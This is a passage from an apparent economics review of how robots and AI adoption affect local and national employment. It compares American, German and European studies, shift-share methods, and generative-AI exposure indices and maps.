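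*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to 402 German regions. Germany is a useful test because it installed far more robots. The average region gained an estimated 4.6 robots per thousand workers over the two decades, and the branches of car manufacturing gained more than 100 per thousand. The most exposed regions were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

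If robots had reduced employment at the same rate as in the United States, the employment rate in the average German region would have fallen by about 1.8 percentage points relative to a region with no exposure (4.6 × 0.39). But Dauth and colleagues found almost no effect on total employment. Each extra robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 2 more jobs in the rest of the local economy.

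Nearly all the job growth outside manufacturing was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security firms. Dauth and colleagues suggest that manufacturers with more robots bought more of these services, and that automation may have encouraged factories to contract out work. If so, some of the new service jobs could be old factory jobs under a different employer, and the true manufacturing loss and service gain would both be smaller than estimated.

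Existing factory workers mostly kept their jobs. In regions with more robots, people who had worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant in 2014, often in a new occupation with better pay and less routine work. They were less likely to have moved to another manufacturing firm. Manufacturing employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. Young people in these regions were also more likely to choose university over vocational training.

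Average earnings barely changed, but workers whose plants kept them gained, while those who had to leave had large losses. Labour law and unions probably explain some of the difference from the United States. Dauth and colleagues note that firing costs give employers a reason to retrain people, and found that manufacturing job losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions.

The finding of no effect on total employment is more certain than the findings of a loss in manufacturing jobs and an offsetting gain in other jobs. When Dauth and colleagues calculated margins of error in the usual way, the fall in manufacturing jobs was almost three times its standard error. With a stricter method designed for shift-share measures, the fall in manufacturing jobs and the rise in other jobs were each only 1.6 times their standard errors. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two. For total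 employment, even the larger of the two margins of error rules out an effect on the German employment rate as large as the American one.

### Other European regions

Results for the rest of Europe do not show whether the American or the German pattern is normal. Separate regional estimates for eight countries vary widely. Employment did clearly worse in Italian regions exposed to robots in the car industry, and in Finnish and Norwegian regions exposed to robots in other industries. The estimates for Denmark, Germany, Spain and Sweden are indistinguishable from zero, and those for the United Kingdom are only weakly negative. Some samples are small, with 49 regions in Spain and 70 in Finland, so one or two industrial areas can change a country's result.

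Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit find that the effects of automation also differ between low-tech and knowledge-intensive European regions. An average for Europe or for one country can therefore be wrong for many of the regions it covers.

### AI-related jobs in the United States, 2000 to 2020

Nobody counts installed AI systems the way the federation counts robots. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (a different paper from Bessen's of the same name), instead use growth in occupations whose workers know machine learning software to estimate where firms are adopting AI. They reason that a firm can't use machine learning without such workers.

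To choose the occupations, Bonfiglioli and colleagues started with 157 software titles that O\*NET lists as common in job advertisements, according to a draft they presented in April 2024. Computer scientists helped them pick out 54 that people use for machine learning or for handling the data it needs. Employers often ask for at least one of these titles in 82 occupations. Bonfiglioli and colleagues kept the occupations that need at least two and draw on training in computing, mathematics, statistics or operations research. This left 19, including data scientists, software developers, web developers and computer support staff.

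A commuting zone's AI adoption over a decade is then:

AI adoption = increase in the number of workers in the 19 occupations ÷ total local employment in 2000

The instrument is a shift-share measure that combines the national growth of these jobs in each of 188 industries with each zone's industry mix in 1980, well before firms could have chosen locations with AI in mind. These jobs grew fastest in computer services, software publishing, company headquarters, consulting and finance.

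The average zone's AI adoption per decade was 0.4 percent of its 2000 employment. Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate that its employment rate would have grown by about 0.6 percentage points more with no adoption. They warn against treating this estimate as what would actually have happened without AI. *Economic Policy*'s summary, *AI adoption and jobs*, omits the warning and attributes the fall to AI.

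Unlike robots, AI affected mainly services, which accounted for about 60 percent of the lost employment. Manufacturing accounted for about 45 percent, and job gains in farming and mining offset a little of the total. Almost all the losses were among people without a bachelor's degree, and 88 percent were among people aged 25 to 44. As with robots, about three-quarters of the people affected left the labour force.

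Employment rose in the best-paid tenth of occupations and fell in the next tenth. It also rose for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs, but part of that gain arises because the 19 occupations used to measure AI adoption are mostly STEM jobs. If about half the population works, the estimate for STEM graduates amounts to roughly 1.2 extra STEM jobs for each AI-related job added, and most of that could be the AI-related job itself.

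The map of AI adoption looks very different from the automation maps of the 2010s. Exposure to AI was high in California, Washington state and Texas, and in Boston, New York, Chicago and Washington, D.C. In the Brookings study, Washington, D.C. had the lowest automation potential of any large metropolitan area. Exposure was low in most of the Midwest, which has many of the factory towns that Brookings rated most at risk.

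### Do computing jobs measure AI?

The 19 occupations include many people whose work has little to do with AI, such as support specialists who reset passwords, and the measure counts them the same as machine-learning engineers. It also covers the 2000s, when few firms used machine learning, so for that decade it mostly shows where companies were hiring ordinary programmers and network staff.

In response, Bonfiglioli and colleagues repeated the analysis with data scientists alone, then with a different list of five occupations drawn up by the economist Gordon Hanson, and got almost the same result each time. Adding measures of local exposure to software, computers and communications equipment barely changed the estimate.

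The data scientist check is weaker than it looks. The occupation was tiny throughout the period and had no separate code in the official classification for most of that time, so the researchers had to reconstruct the earlier figures from conversion tables. Data scientists also tend to work in the same places as other computing staff. A similar result for data scientists may therefore only show that employment was weaker in places with growing technology sectors, whatever the technology was.

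The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. A simple comparison of adoption and employment, with the same control variables but no instrument, implies a fall of about 0.1 points for the average zone, compared with 0.6 in the headline estimate. Using the instrument without the other controls gives about 0.3. Bonfiglioli and colleagues expect the simple comparison to understate the fall, because a booming local economy hires more computing staff and more workers of other kinds. That is plausible, but the headline figure depends on it. If half the population works, the headline figure also implies that about four other jobs were lost for each AI-related job added, a net loss of about three. One engineer's software can replace many workers elsewhere in a company, but those workers may live in other commuting zones.

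### What the estimates assume

A shift-share estimate is valid only if nothing else affected the same industries, or the places that specialise in them, at the same time. Researchers can defend this assumption by arguing that places had their earlier industry mix for unrelated reasons, or that technology improved faster in some industries for reasons unconnected with local conditions. Bonfiglioli and colleagues make the second argument, which rests on only 19 industries in the robot data.

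Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry's share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the differences in robot exposure between American zones. Their study therefore largely compares car-making areas with everywhere else, and any other problem for American carmakers between 1990 and 2007 could look like an effect of robots. To check, they measured exposure to robots in car plants separately from exposure to robots in all other industries. An extra robot in car plants reduced the employment rate by 0.46 points, compared with 0.37 points for one in other industries, a difference well within the margin of error. Output also grew in the industries that adopted the most robots, which would be surprising if they were losing customers.

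Places that bought robots might already have been losing jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between a zone's later robot exposure and its changes in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990, and allowing for those changes made no difference to their estimate. In Germany, the regions that later had the most robots had previously seen faster growth in manufacturing jobs, so an old decline can't explain their later losses. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that places that later adopted more AI had slightly better employment growth between 1980 and 2000, but the difference could be due to chance.

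The robot figures contained information that the trend of the 1970s and 1980s did not, because a planner who extended that trend would have missed the later losses in the robot zones. The weak growth in Ontario's regions with high risk scores, by contrast, came before anyone had scored them.

Chinese imports grew rapidly in the same years and also hurt factory towns. But the manufacturing industries that bought robots were mostly not the ones competing with China, and the correlation between robot adoption and Chinese import competition is −0.39. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added Chinese imports and the routine share of local jobs to their equation, the effect of a robot changed only from 0.43 to 0.45 points.

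The result depends on adjusting for textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots and were shrinking anyway because of imports and digital media. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect on employment is about 30 percent smaller, since many places with few robots were losing jobs too. To make the same adjustment in 1990, a forecaster would have had to know that those industries were about to decline.

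Ordinary methods calculate margins of error as if two car towns in different states were independent pieces of evidence, but both will lose jobs if car sales fall. Dauth and colleagues used a stricter calculation from Adão and co-authors (2019), who identified the problem, and it nearly doubled the margin of error on German manufacturing jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main tables allow for similarities between zones in the same state, but not between distant zones with the same industries. Their estimate is about seven times its standard error, so it would still be statistically significant if the standard error doubled. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that a correction of this kind made little difference to their results.

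Bonfiglioli and colleagues also calculated how badly their instrument would have to fail to make the result uninformative. Industry mix would need its own effect on employment, separate from AI, at least 60 percent as large as the effect of a comparable change in AI adoption. Whether its effect was that large is a matter of judgment, because industries that hire many computing staff also differ from others in pay, location and use of contractors abroad. Allowing for the share of local jobs that could move abroad increased the estimated effect of AI.

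### From estimates to forecasts

Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot purchases up to 2007 to explain employment up to 2007. A forecaster would first need to know how many robots each industry was going to buy. Europe's lead gives only a little advance notice. The American robot stock was about 20 percent below the average of the five European countries and doubled between 2000 and the late 2000s, so at that pace the United States was only about two years behind. Earlier sales would also give no warning of a sudden change, such as the car industry's faster purchases in the 2000s.

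The forecaster would also need to know how many jobs each robot affects, which varies between countries and periods. Applying the American figure to Germany gives a large job loss that never happened. Even within the United States, Bonfiglioli and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect ranges from about 1.1 to 3.2 points of employment for each percentage point of adoption, depending on which places and industries they leave out.

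A researcher could run a fair test with some of the existing data. They could estimate the effect of robots on employment using only data from 1990 to 2000, predict each zone's employment in 2007 from the robot purchases known in 2000, and compare the errors with those of a forecast based on past growth. Adding a third forecast based on Frey and Osborne's probabilities would show whether installed robots predict employment better than risk scores when neither forecast uses later data. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main tables include the routine share but not those probabilities, so they don't show which predicts better.

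The same test would be harder for AI. AI-related jobs were a roughly constant share of American employment in the 2000s and grew quickly only after 2010. A forecaster in 2010 would have had almost no adoption to learn from and would have had to guess which of the 188 industries were about to start hiring for these jobs.

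## Why do local effects differ from national ones?

A study that compares places measures how much worse the exposed ones did than the rest. It can't show whether the country gained or lost jobs, because any effect of a technology that is the same everywhere drops out of the comparison. AI can therefore reduce employment in the cities that adopt it, relative to other cities, while raising employment in the country as a whole.

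### The same gap with two national results

Suppose a technology affects two regions of equal size, and only the first uses it much. The table shows the technology's effect on the share of people with a job, in percentage points, in two invented cases.

| | Exposed region | Other region | Gap | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Case 2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

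Economists call the gap the relative effect and the national figure the aggregate effect. When they have hundreds of places, they estimate the gap as a slope:

change in a place's employment rate = common change + slope × exposure

If exposure is 1 in the first region and 0 in the second, the slope is −1.0 in both cases, and only the common change differs. Researchers can estimate the common change, but the estimate also includes the effects of everything else that happened to the whole country, such as a recession or a rise in interest rates. If the employment rate in the unexposed region rose by 0.6 points, the technology may have caused the whole rise, or it may have reduced what would have been a 1.2-point rise.

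The gap can also be misleading if the two regions affect each other. If ten people lose their jobs in the exposed region and find work in the other, the gap is 20 jobs (−10 versus +10), although the national total is the same. If they remain out of work instead and buy less from the other region, jobs disappear there too, and the gap understates the total job loss.

### AI adoption and local employment, 2010 to 2021

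In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, tried to estimate both the relative and the aggregate effect of the AI that American firms adopted before ChatGPT. Huang first estimated the relative effect by comparing 722 commuting zones. The adoption figures are from a Census Bureau survey with 2021 data on five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. Huang averaged the five adoption rates in each of 47 industries. The highest average, in data processing and hosting, was only 6 percent.

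Huang then built a shift-share measure from these rates and each zone's industry mix in 2010, assuming that no firm used AI that year. The instrument combines AI adoption in the European Union with each zone's industry mix in 1990, before information technology was widespread. Huang also adjusted for population, education, the share of routine jobs, and exposure to robots and Chinese imports.

Zones with AI adoption one standard deviation higher had an employment rate 0.98 percentage points lower and wages 2.34 percent lower by the end of the period. One standard deviation, a typical difference between zones, is only about 1.3 more firms per thousand using AI. Zones at the 75th percentile of adoption had an employment rate 1.25 points lower and wages 3 percent lower than zones at the 25th.

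Some of Huang's checks support the estimates. Zones that later adopted more AI had no unusual changes in employment between 1980 and 2010, so a decline that began earlier is unlikely to explain these estimates. The results are also similar if the period ends in 2019, before the pandemic. But the employment estimate is only about 2.4 times its standard error, and it shrinks by a quarter if Huang uses the industry mix of 1995 instead of 1990. The standard errors also allow only for similarities between zones in the same state. If the stricter method that Dauth and colleagues used nearly doubled them, as it did for German manufacturing jobs, Huang's estimate would be indistinguishable from zero.

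Bonfiglioli and colleagues also found weaker employment where AI adoption was higher, but their results differ from Huang's on who lost work. They found most of the losses among people aged 25 to 44. Huang found the clearest losses among people aged 16 to 25 and over 45, and no statistically significant loss among those in between. The studies cover somewhat different years, but the difference is large given that both try to measure the same effect.

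### From a local gap to a national figure

Huang (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported only the regional estimates, and in 2025 Huang added a model of the whole economy. In this model, a firm can pay a one-off cost for AI that does some tasks more cheaply than workers, but only the more productive firms sell enough to justify the cost. Adoption reduces the need for workers in those tasks, but it also lowers prices and raises profits. Households everywhere spend part of their higher income on goods from all the zones and part on local services that still need workers. Huang chose the model's unknown values so that it reproduces the regional estimates exactly, then calculated the change for the country.

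If AI does a task for 27 percent less than a worker would, one more adopting firm in every thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99 percent. In the regional estimate, the same amount of adoption lowers the employment rate by about 0.75 points. With smaller savings, the national effect shrinks and then turns negative. For savings below 30 percent, it ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points for the employment rate and from −0.8 to +1.0 percent for wages.

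Whether automation raises or lowers total employment depends on how much money the firm saves by replacing its workers. Suppose an insurer pays 400 clerks $20 million a year. If AI does their work for $19 million, the 400 jobs disappear and customers and owners gain only $1 million. If AI does it for $14.6 million, a 27 percent saving, the same 400 jobs disappear but customers and owners have $5.4 million more to spend, some of it on other people's work. For the same number of jobs replaced, employment therefore suffers most when the technology is barely cheaper than the workers.

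The regional data measure only the gap between zones. If that gap is 0.75 points, the average zone ends up 0.14 points ahead only if every zone also gains about 0.89 points. Even the pessimistic figure of −0.20 requires a common gain of about 0.55 points. The common gain comes entirely from the model, and the regional estimates would be the same without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. In the baseline version, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 5.45 percent and income from profits and capital by almost 30 percent. Effects that large would be hard to miss in the national accounts, especially since the leading industry already had 60 adopters per thousand firms. The 27 percent saving averages the results of two experiments with generative AI, one on writing and one on customer service, but Huang's data cover the years before firms had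 such tools. Huang acknowledges that the 27 percent figure is at the high end, so the true effect for 2010 to 2021 could easily be negative.

The model also leaves out the cost of shipping goods between zones, differences in workers' skills, and the time people take to find new jobs. Huang notes that leaving out job search time could make employment and wages look too high in the short run. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a similar framework for robots and got a national loss about half the size of the local one. Huang's range is useful mainly because it shows that the saving from AI is the number to measure, but it doesn't settle whether AI raised or lowered national employment.

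### How the gains and losses end up in different places

The invented insurer shows how a town can lose money when the country as a whole doesn't. If 1 percent of its customers live in the town where the 400 clerks worked, and the whole $5.4 million saving goes into lower premiums, the town loses $20 million in pay and gets back about $54,000 in lower premiums. The other $14.6 million, which the insurer now spends on AI, goes to software companies and data centres that are probably elsewhere. Across the country, the insurer and its customers still spend the same $20 million, but very little of it reaches the town.

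The clerks also used to eat out, hire builders and pay local taxes. When they cut back, restaurants and shops that use no AI lose business too. Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses of this kind around robot-using factories. In Huang's data, employment fell about as much in low-wage services as in manufacturing. Reduced local spending would fit that pattern, but Huang's low-wage services include the information industry, which adopted AI early, so AI may have caused some of those losses directly.

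Trade can spread automation's harms and benefits to other regions. Another town that sold furniture to the clerks loses customers, while one that makes the insurer's software gains them. In Huang's model, goods cost the same everywhere, so distance doesn't matter, but a depressed town probably hurts its neighbours more than places a thousand miles away. However, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found only weak evidence that losses from import competition spread to nearby areas.

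Recent American evidence suggests that migration evens out local job losses less than economists long expected. They thought laid-off workers would move to places with vacancies, so that wages and employment rates would converge and a loss in one town would become a slight loss everywhere. Huang's assumption that nobody moves is too strict, but it is closer to the evidence than the older view.

New jobs also tend to appear in particular places. Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel's *Reducing automation risk through career mobility* followed a 10 percent sample of Swedish workers from 2005 to 2013. The largest cities accounted for 58 percent of all new jobs and 65 percent of new jobs with low automation risk on Frey and Osborne's scores. Workers in those cities were more likely to move into a low-risk job, mostly by changing employer, and this held after the researchers controlled for fixed differences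 between individuals. A person's chance of changing to a different kind of work therefore depends partly on where they live, though the study doesn't show that these workers escaped automation, because Frey and Osborne's scores predict employment poorly.

### The import shock from China

Imports from China are the best-documented case of local losses that lasted for many years. According to Autor, Dorn and Hanson, China's share of the world's manufacturing exports was about 3 percent in 1991 and almost 18 percent in 2015, having levelled off around 2010. Because the growth stopped, researchers could follow what happened to American towns afterwards.

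*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked employers' records to census data for 2000 to 2019. The table shows its estimates for a commuting zone with import competition one standard deviation higher than another's. The first three rows are in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| Relative change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
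| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their residents had work because their populations had grown faster. For example, if a zone with 1,000 working-age residents and 700 jobs gains 21 jobs and 50 residents, its employment rate falls from 70 to 68.7 percent. A forecast of trouble in these places would therefore look right if judged by the employment rate, even though the job count would make it look wrong.

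The new jobs mostly went to people other than the former factory workers. More than half of the gains were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. College graduates accounted for 2.1 of the 3.5 points of growth outside manufacturing. Former factory workers were more likely to have stopped working or to hold lower-paid jobs, and less likely to have found work in another commuting zone. An abstract of *Places versus People* reports that the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs.

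The evidence is less settled on population than on the employment rate. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that population declined slowly in exposed zones, with only immigrants and people aged 25 to 39 leaving in noticeable numbers. The 2025 study found that the working-age population was about 5 percent larger by 2019 than it would otherwise have been, or 3 percent after adjusting for earlier population patterns. The 2021 study adjusts for more characteristics of each zone. The rebound in jobs depends on which population estimate is right, but both studies found that employment rates stayed lower.

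Housing may have kept people from leaving. The conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock* suggests that falling house prices made it cheaper for renters to stay and harder for owners to sell, while housing in big coastal cities was too expensive for low-wage workers. Similarly, coal employment began a long decline after 1980, but the population of coal areas did not clearly fall until more than 25 years later. By contrast, the places that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest recovered much more of their employment, and their populations grew.

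The country as a whole probably gained a little from trade with China, mainly through lower prices, but this depends on the model. In two of the three models that Autor, Dorn and Hanson compare, the average American's real income rises by about 0.2 percent. In the third, where trade between regions is costly and industries benefit from scale, it falls by 0.35 percent. The first two also imply much smaller differences between places than those in the data. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2016) earlier reported that gains in other industries had not yet offset the national job losses.

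To estimate how many places lost outright, Autor, Dorn and Hanson added different national gains to each zone's relative change in income.

| Assumed national gain in income | Zones that still lost | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

The relative estimates are identical in all three rows. The number of places that lose falls by almost two-thirds because of an assumption about the price benefits of trade, which the regional comparison can't measure.

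Some economists think the local effects were smaller than first estimated. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that later studies tend to reduce the estimated effect by more than half once they address problems in the original analysis. Smaller relative losses would mean fewer zones in every row. Imports are also a limited guide to automation. Competing imports close factories, whereas a factory that buys robots usually produces more, and in Germany most of its existing workers stayed. The effects of imports show how slowly American places adjust to a large loss of jobs, but they don't show how large a loss AI will cause.

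### Why places with the same score diverge

San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was highly exposed to Chinese imports because it made a lot of computer hardware. But its well-paid jobs outside manufacturing grew so much that Autor and colleagues excluded it as an outlier from their 2025 analysis. A score based on a place's initial industries or occupations can't distinguish San Jose from a furniture town in North Carolina.

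Local effects depend partly on how many firms adopt the technology. In Huang's model, the upfront cost limits AI to the more productive firms. If this is roughly right, adoption could differ a lot between two towns with the same number of insurance clerks, because a national company's head office can spread the cost over millions of policies and a small agency can't.

The range of local employers may also matter. The conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock* reports that import competition seems to have done the most damage in smaller places that depended on a few industries. The difference between these places and more diverse ones was often too small to rule out chance, and the draft calls the finding tentative. The Swedish study gives a reason to expect such a difference, since workers there mostly reached safer jobs by changing employer, which is harder in a town with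 few employers.

A place's age mix affects who bears the loss. Autor and colleagues describe older factory workers staying in the area as they aged, while new jobs went to people who had never worked in the factories. In Germany, robots mainly reduced the hiring of young people. Two towns with equal scores could therefore have very different results if one has many 55-year-olds who stop working and the other has many 20-year-olds who start their careers in a different industry.

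Local effects depend partly on workers' skills and occupations. Import competition did more lasting damage in areas with fewer college graduates. Employment may also grow in one occupation and shrink in another with similar exposure. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) combined exposure measures with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections to 2033. Accountants and information security analysts are highly exposed, but the Bureau expects their numbers to grow. It expects the numbers of payroll clerks, data entry workers and customer service staff to fall. A city with many accountants and a city with many payroll clerks could therefore have the same exposure but different changes in employment. These are projections, though, and the one for accountants may be wrong.

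The evidence on whether labour institutions protect workers is mixed. Germany's unions and labour law probably protected its factory workers from robots. Within the United States, however, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* cites research finding that Chinese imports did as much harm in states with weaker unions or lower minimum wages as elsewhere. The effects varied much more between countries, partly because of exports. Job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, than in the United States and Britain. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because their factories used imported parts.

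### AI use and the capacity to change jobs

AI use varies across the United States. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that Washington, D.C., had 3.82 times as much Claude use as its share of the working-age population would imply. California accounted for 25.3 percent of national use. States with 1 percent higher output per head had about 1.8 percent more use relative to population.

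These differences are shrinking. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten highest-use states' share of use per person had fallen from 40 to 38 percent since its previous report. If this continues, early adoption will explain less of why places diverge, but a two-point fall between two reports is a weak basis for predicting when.

The usage figures also describe people with free or paid personal accounts at one company. They include questions about sport and home repairs but leave out systems that firms have built into their own software, which may matter more for jobs. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that use was higher in states with more computing workers, so high use partly reflects a state's job mix, which exposure scores already cover. To test whether adoption makes equally exposed places diverge, a researcher would have to compare people in the same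 occupation in different places.

Workers also differ in how easily they could change jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the workforce, on characteristics that help people cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of the total, combined high exposure with low capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

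According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, these 6.1 million workers make up a larger share of the workforce in smaller metropolitan areas, college towns, the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest. This could change which places look vulnerable, since heavy AI use is concentrated in richer states with more technical jobs. But the capacity scores are averages for whole occupations, so a clerk in Boston gets the same score as a clerk in a town with two large employers. The Swedish results suggest that the Boston clerk would find different work more easily, though perhaps only slightly, because the advantage of big cities in Sweden went mainly to highly educated, native-born men, and about 86 percent of the 6.1 million American workers are women.

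## Where do generative-AI indices place the exposure, and do they agree?

Recent indices place exposure to generative AI mainly in office, technical and professional jobs, and therefore in large, well-educated cities. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, leads the American rankings. The indices agree much less on which occupations are most exposed, and hardly at all on how many workers are exposed. With one widely used set of ratings, the number of exposed American workers can be 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending on how much weight a researcher gives to speed-ups that need additional software.

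### Three ways to score a job

Felten, Raj and Seamans start from the abilities that a job requires. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the method, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated how closely each AI application, such as image recognition or language modelling, relates to each ability on a list from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in the job.

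Suppose there are only two abilities, and the respondents' ratings come to 0.8 for written comprehension and 0.1 for arm-hand steadiness. If their importance is 4 and 1 for an actuary, the actuary's score is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 5, or 0.66. If their importance is 2 and 4 for a roofer, the roofer's score is (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) ÷ 6, or 0.33. The actuary scores higher because the job depends more on reading. In the real index, genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores. But a link between AI and an ability doesn't show that a machine could do any particular part of the job. For example, genetic counsellors need good oral comprehension, and software can transcribe speech, but that doesn't show it can counsel a patient.

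Eloundou and co-authors rate each task by whether a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They collected one set of ratings from people who know language models well and another from GPT-4. In the version that most researchers use, a task counts for half if the saving depends on additional software or on the ability to interpret images. General paediatricians score 0.48, which could mean either that nearly all of their tasks would need additional software to achieve the saving or that the model alone could achieve it for about half of them.

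Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft based their index on how people use the Copilot assistant. They had language models label each conversation with two work activities, the one the user was trying to do and the one the assistant performed. If someone asks how to mend a boiler, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the assistant's is giving advice. For each activity, they measured whether it came up often enough to count, how often the assistant completed it, and how much of it the assistant could handle.

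Suppose Copilot users often ask for help with giving information to the public, and Copilot succeeds 80 percent of the time and can handle half of the activity. The activity then scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If it makes up 60 percent of a receptionist's work and the other 40 percent never comes up in conversations, the receptionist scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

The weakness of this method is that the activities are broad. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, gives an example. O\*NET puts a proofreader's task of writing headlines and a bailiff's task of announcing the judge under the same activity, providing information to the public. Conversations about headlines therefore also raise the bailiff's score.

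### Three Brookings maps

Brookings has mapped exposure across the United States three times, using different scores each time. The January 2019 map used McKinsey's estimates and showed the highest exposure in small manufacturing towns. That November, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) replaced those estimates with scores from Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford.

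Webb's scores link the older automation forecasts to the current indices, because they cover only AI but predate language models like ChatGPT. Webb collected 16,400 patents that mention terms such as "neural network" and used a program to extract pairs of verbs and objects from their titles, such as "diagnose disease". The program did the same for O\*NET's task descriptions. For example, a doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition yields "interpret test" and "diagnose condition". The more often a job's pairs turn up in AI patents, the higher its score.

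The scores are in standard deviations from the average occupation. Market research analysts are at 3.03, computer programmers at 1.96 and restaurant cooks at −1.37. Some results are odd, such as web developers at −0.07, slightly below plumbers at 0.22. A method that compares verbs and nouns can miss work that patents and job descriptions describe in different words.

San Jose ranked first among the 100 largest metropolitan areas on the November map. Bakersfield, California, came second, mainly because Webb's scores are higher for farm work than for any other occupational group. Factory cities such as Greenville, Grand Rapids and Detroit were also in the top six. Las Vegas, which had looked highly exposed in January, ranked 98th.

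Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* (2025) then used the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors. San Jose was again at the top, this time with San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington. The table compares the three maps.

| | January 2019 | November 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | McKinsey's analysts | Webb's patent matching | Eloundou and co-authors' task ratings |
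| Technology covered | Robots, software and AI together | Machine learning | Language models |
| Examples of high exposure | Toledo, Kokomo | San Jose, Bakersfield, Greenville | San Jose, San Francisco, New York, Washington |
| Examples of low exposure | Washington, Ithaca | McAllen, Las Vegas | Las Vegas, Toledo, Fort Wayne |

The first two maps are only ten months apart, so new technology can explain almost none of the change between them. Muro and his co-authors concluded that their January scores had mixed AI with robots and ordinary software, which obscured what was distinctive about AI. Las Vegas moved because McKinsey had rated food preparation as highly automatable, but few of the verbs and nouns that describe it appear in AI patents.

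Some of the movement in the rankings reflects changes in the technology between November 2019 and 2025. New York, San Francisco and Washington were outside the top 15 in Webb's ranking. Webb's scores were only slightly above average for legal work and below average for office support. By 2023 language models could draft, summarise and write code, so it makes sense that cities where many people do that work rose.

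Factory cities fell between the 2019 and 2025 maps mostly because the method changed. Car and textile makers scored high in 2019 because manufacturers can use machine learning to spot defective products and predict when equipment will fail. Those uses still exist, but the 2025 map doesn't count them because Eloundou and co-authors asked only about language models. The two maps therefore don't show that Detroit or Toledo has become safer from AI.

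Brookings also seems to misdescribe its 2025 figures. It reports that 43 percent of workers in San Jose could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. But according to its note on method, the researchers averaged the ratings of each city's occupations, weighted by local employment, which gives the average exposure of the city's jobs. If every job in a city had a rating of 0.43, the average would be 43 percent, although nobody would have half of their tasks exposed. The percentages are therefore probably not shares of workers, though the order of the cities is unaffected.

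Average exposure also differs fairly little between types of place, at 35 percent in highly urban counties and 30 percent in rural ones. It varies more within California, from 26.7 percent in mountainous Mono County to 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose.

### The 2026 rankings

In March 2026, Digital Planet published two measures for every American metropolitan area. The simpler one is the usual weighted average of occupation scores, which combine the work of Eloundou, Felten and an earlier index by Brynjolfsson and co-authors. In Abilene, Texas, it is 0.50.

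The second measure forecasts job losses, which the other recent rankings avoid doing. The researchers combine records of Claude and Copilot use to estimate which tasks AI is already automating. These records have no natural unit, so the researchers assume that the most affected tasks are already 25 percent automated and scale the others to match. They then move every task forward by the same distance along an S-shaped curve. A task that is 1 percent automated today ends up at 60 percent, and one at 10 percent ends up at 94 percent. They convert lost tasks into lost jobs using a relationship that the economists Autor and Thompson estimated from past decades, and reduce the losses for physical work.

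The result is that 9.3 million of 151 million jobs are at risk, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Writers and authors would lose 57 percent of their jobs, and computer programmers 55 percent. San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco would be among the places losing the largest shares. Kokomo is among the least affected places and Ithaca is among the 25 most affected, which reverses their positions on the January 2019 map.

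The total depends heavily on the assumed distance along the curve. If the researchers had moved each task three units instead of five, the task that starts at 1 percent would end at 17 percent instead of 60. They write that the distance has no fixed equivalent in years, yet they present the losses as likely within two to five years. They also left out new jobs that AI might create. Few occupations in past decades probably lost most of their tasks that quickly, so the past relationship between lost tasks and lost jobs may not hold.

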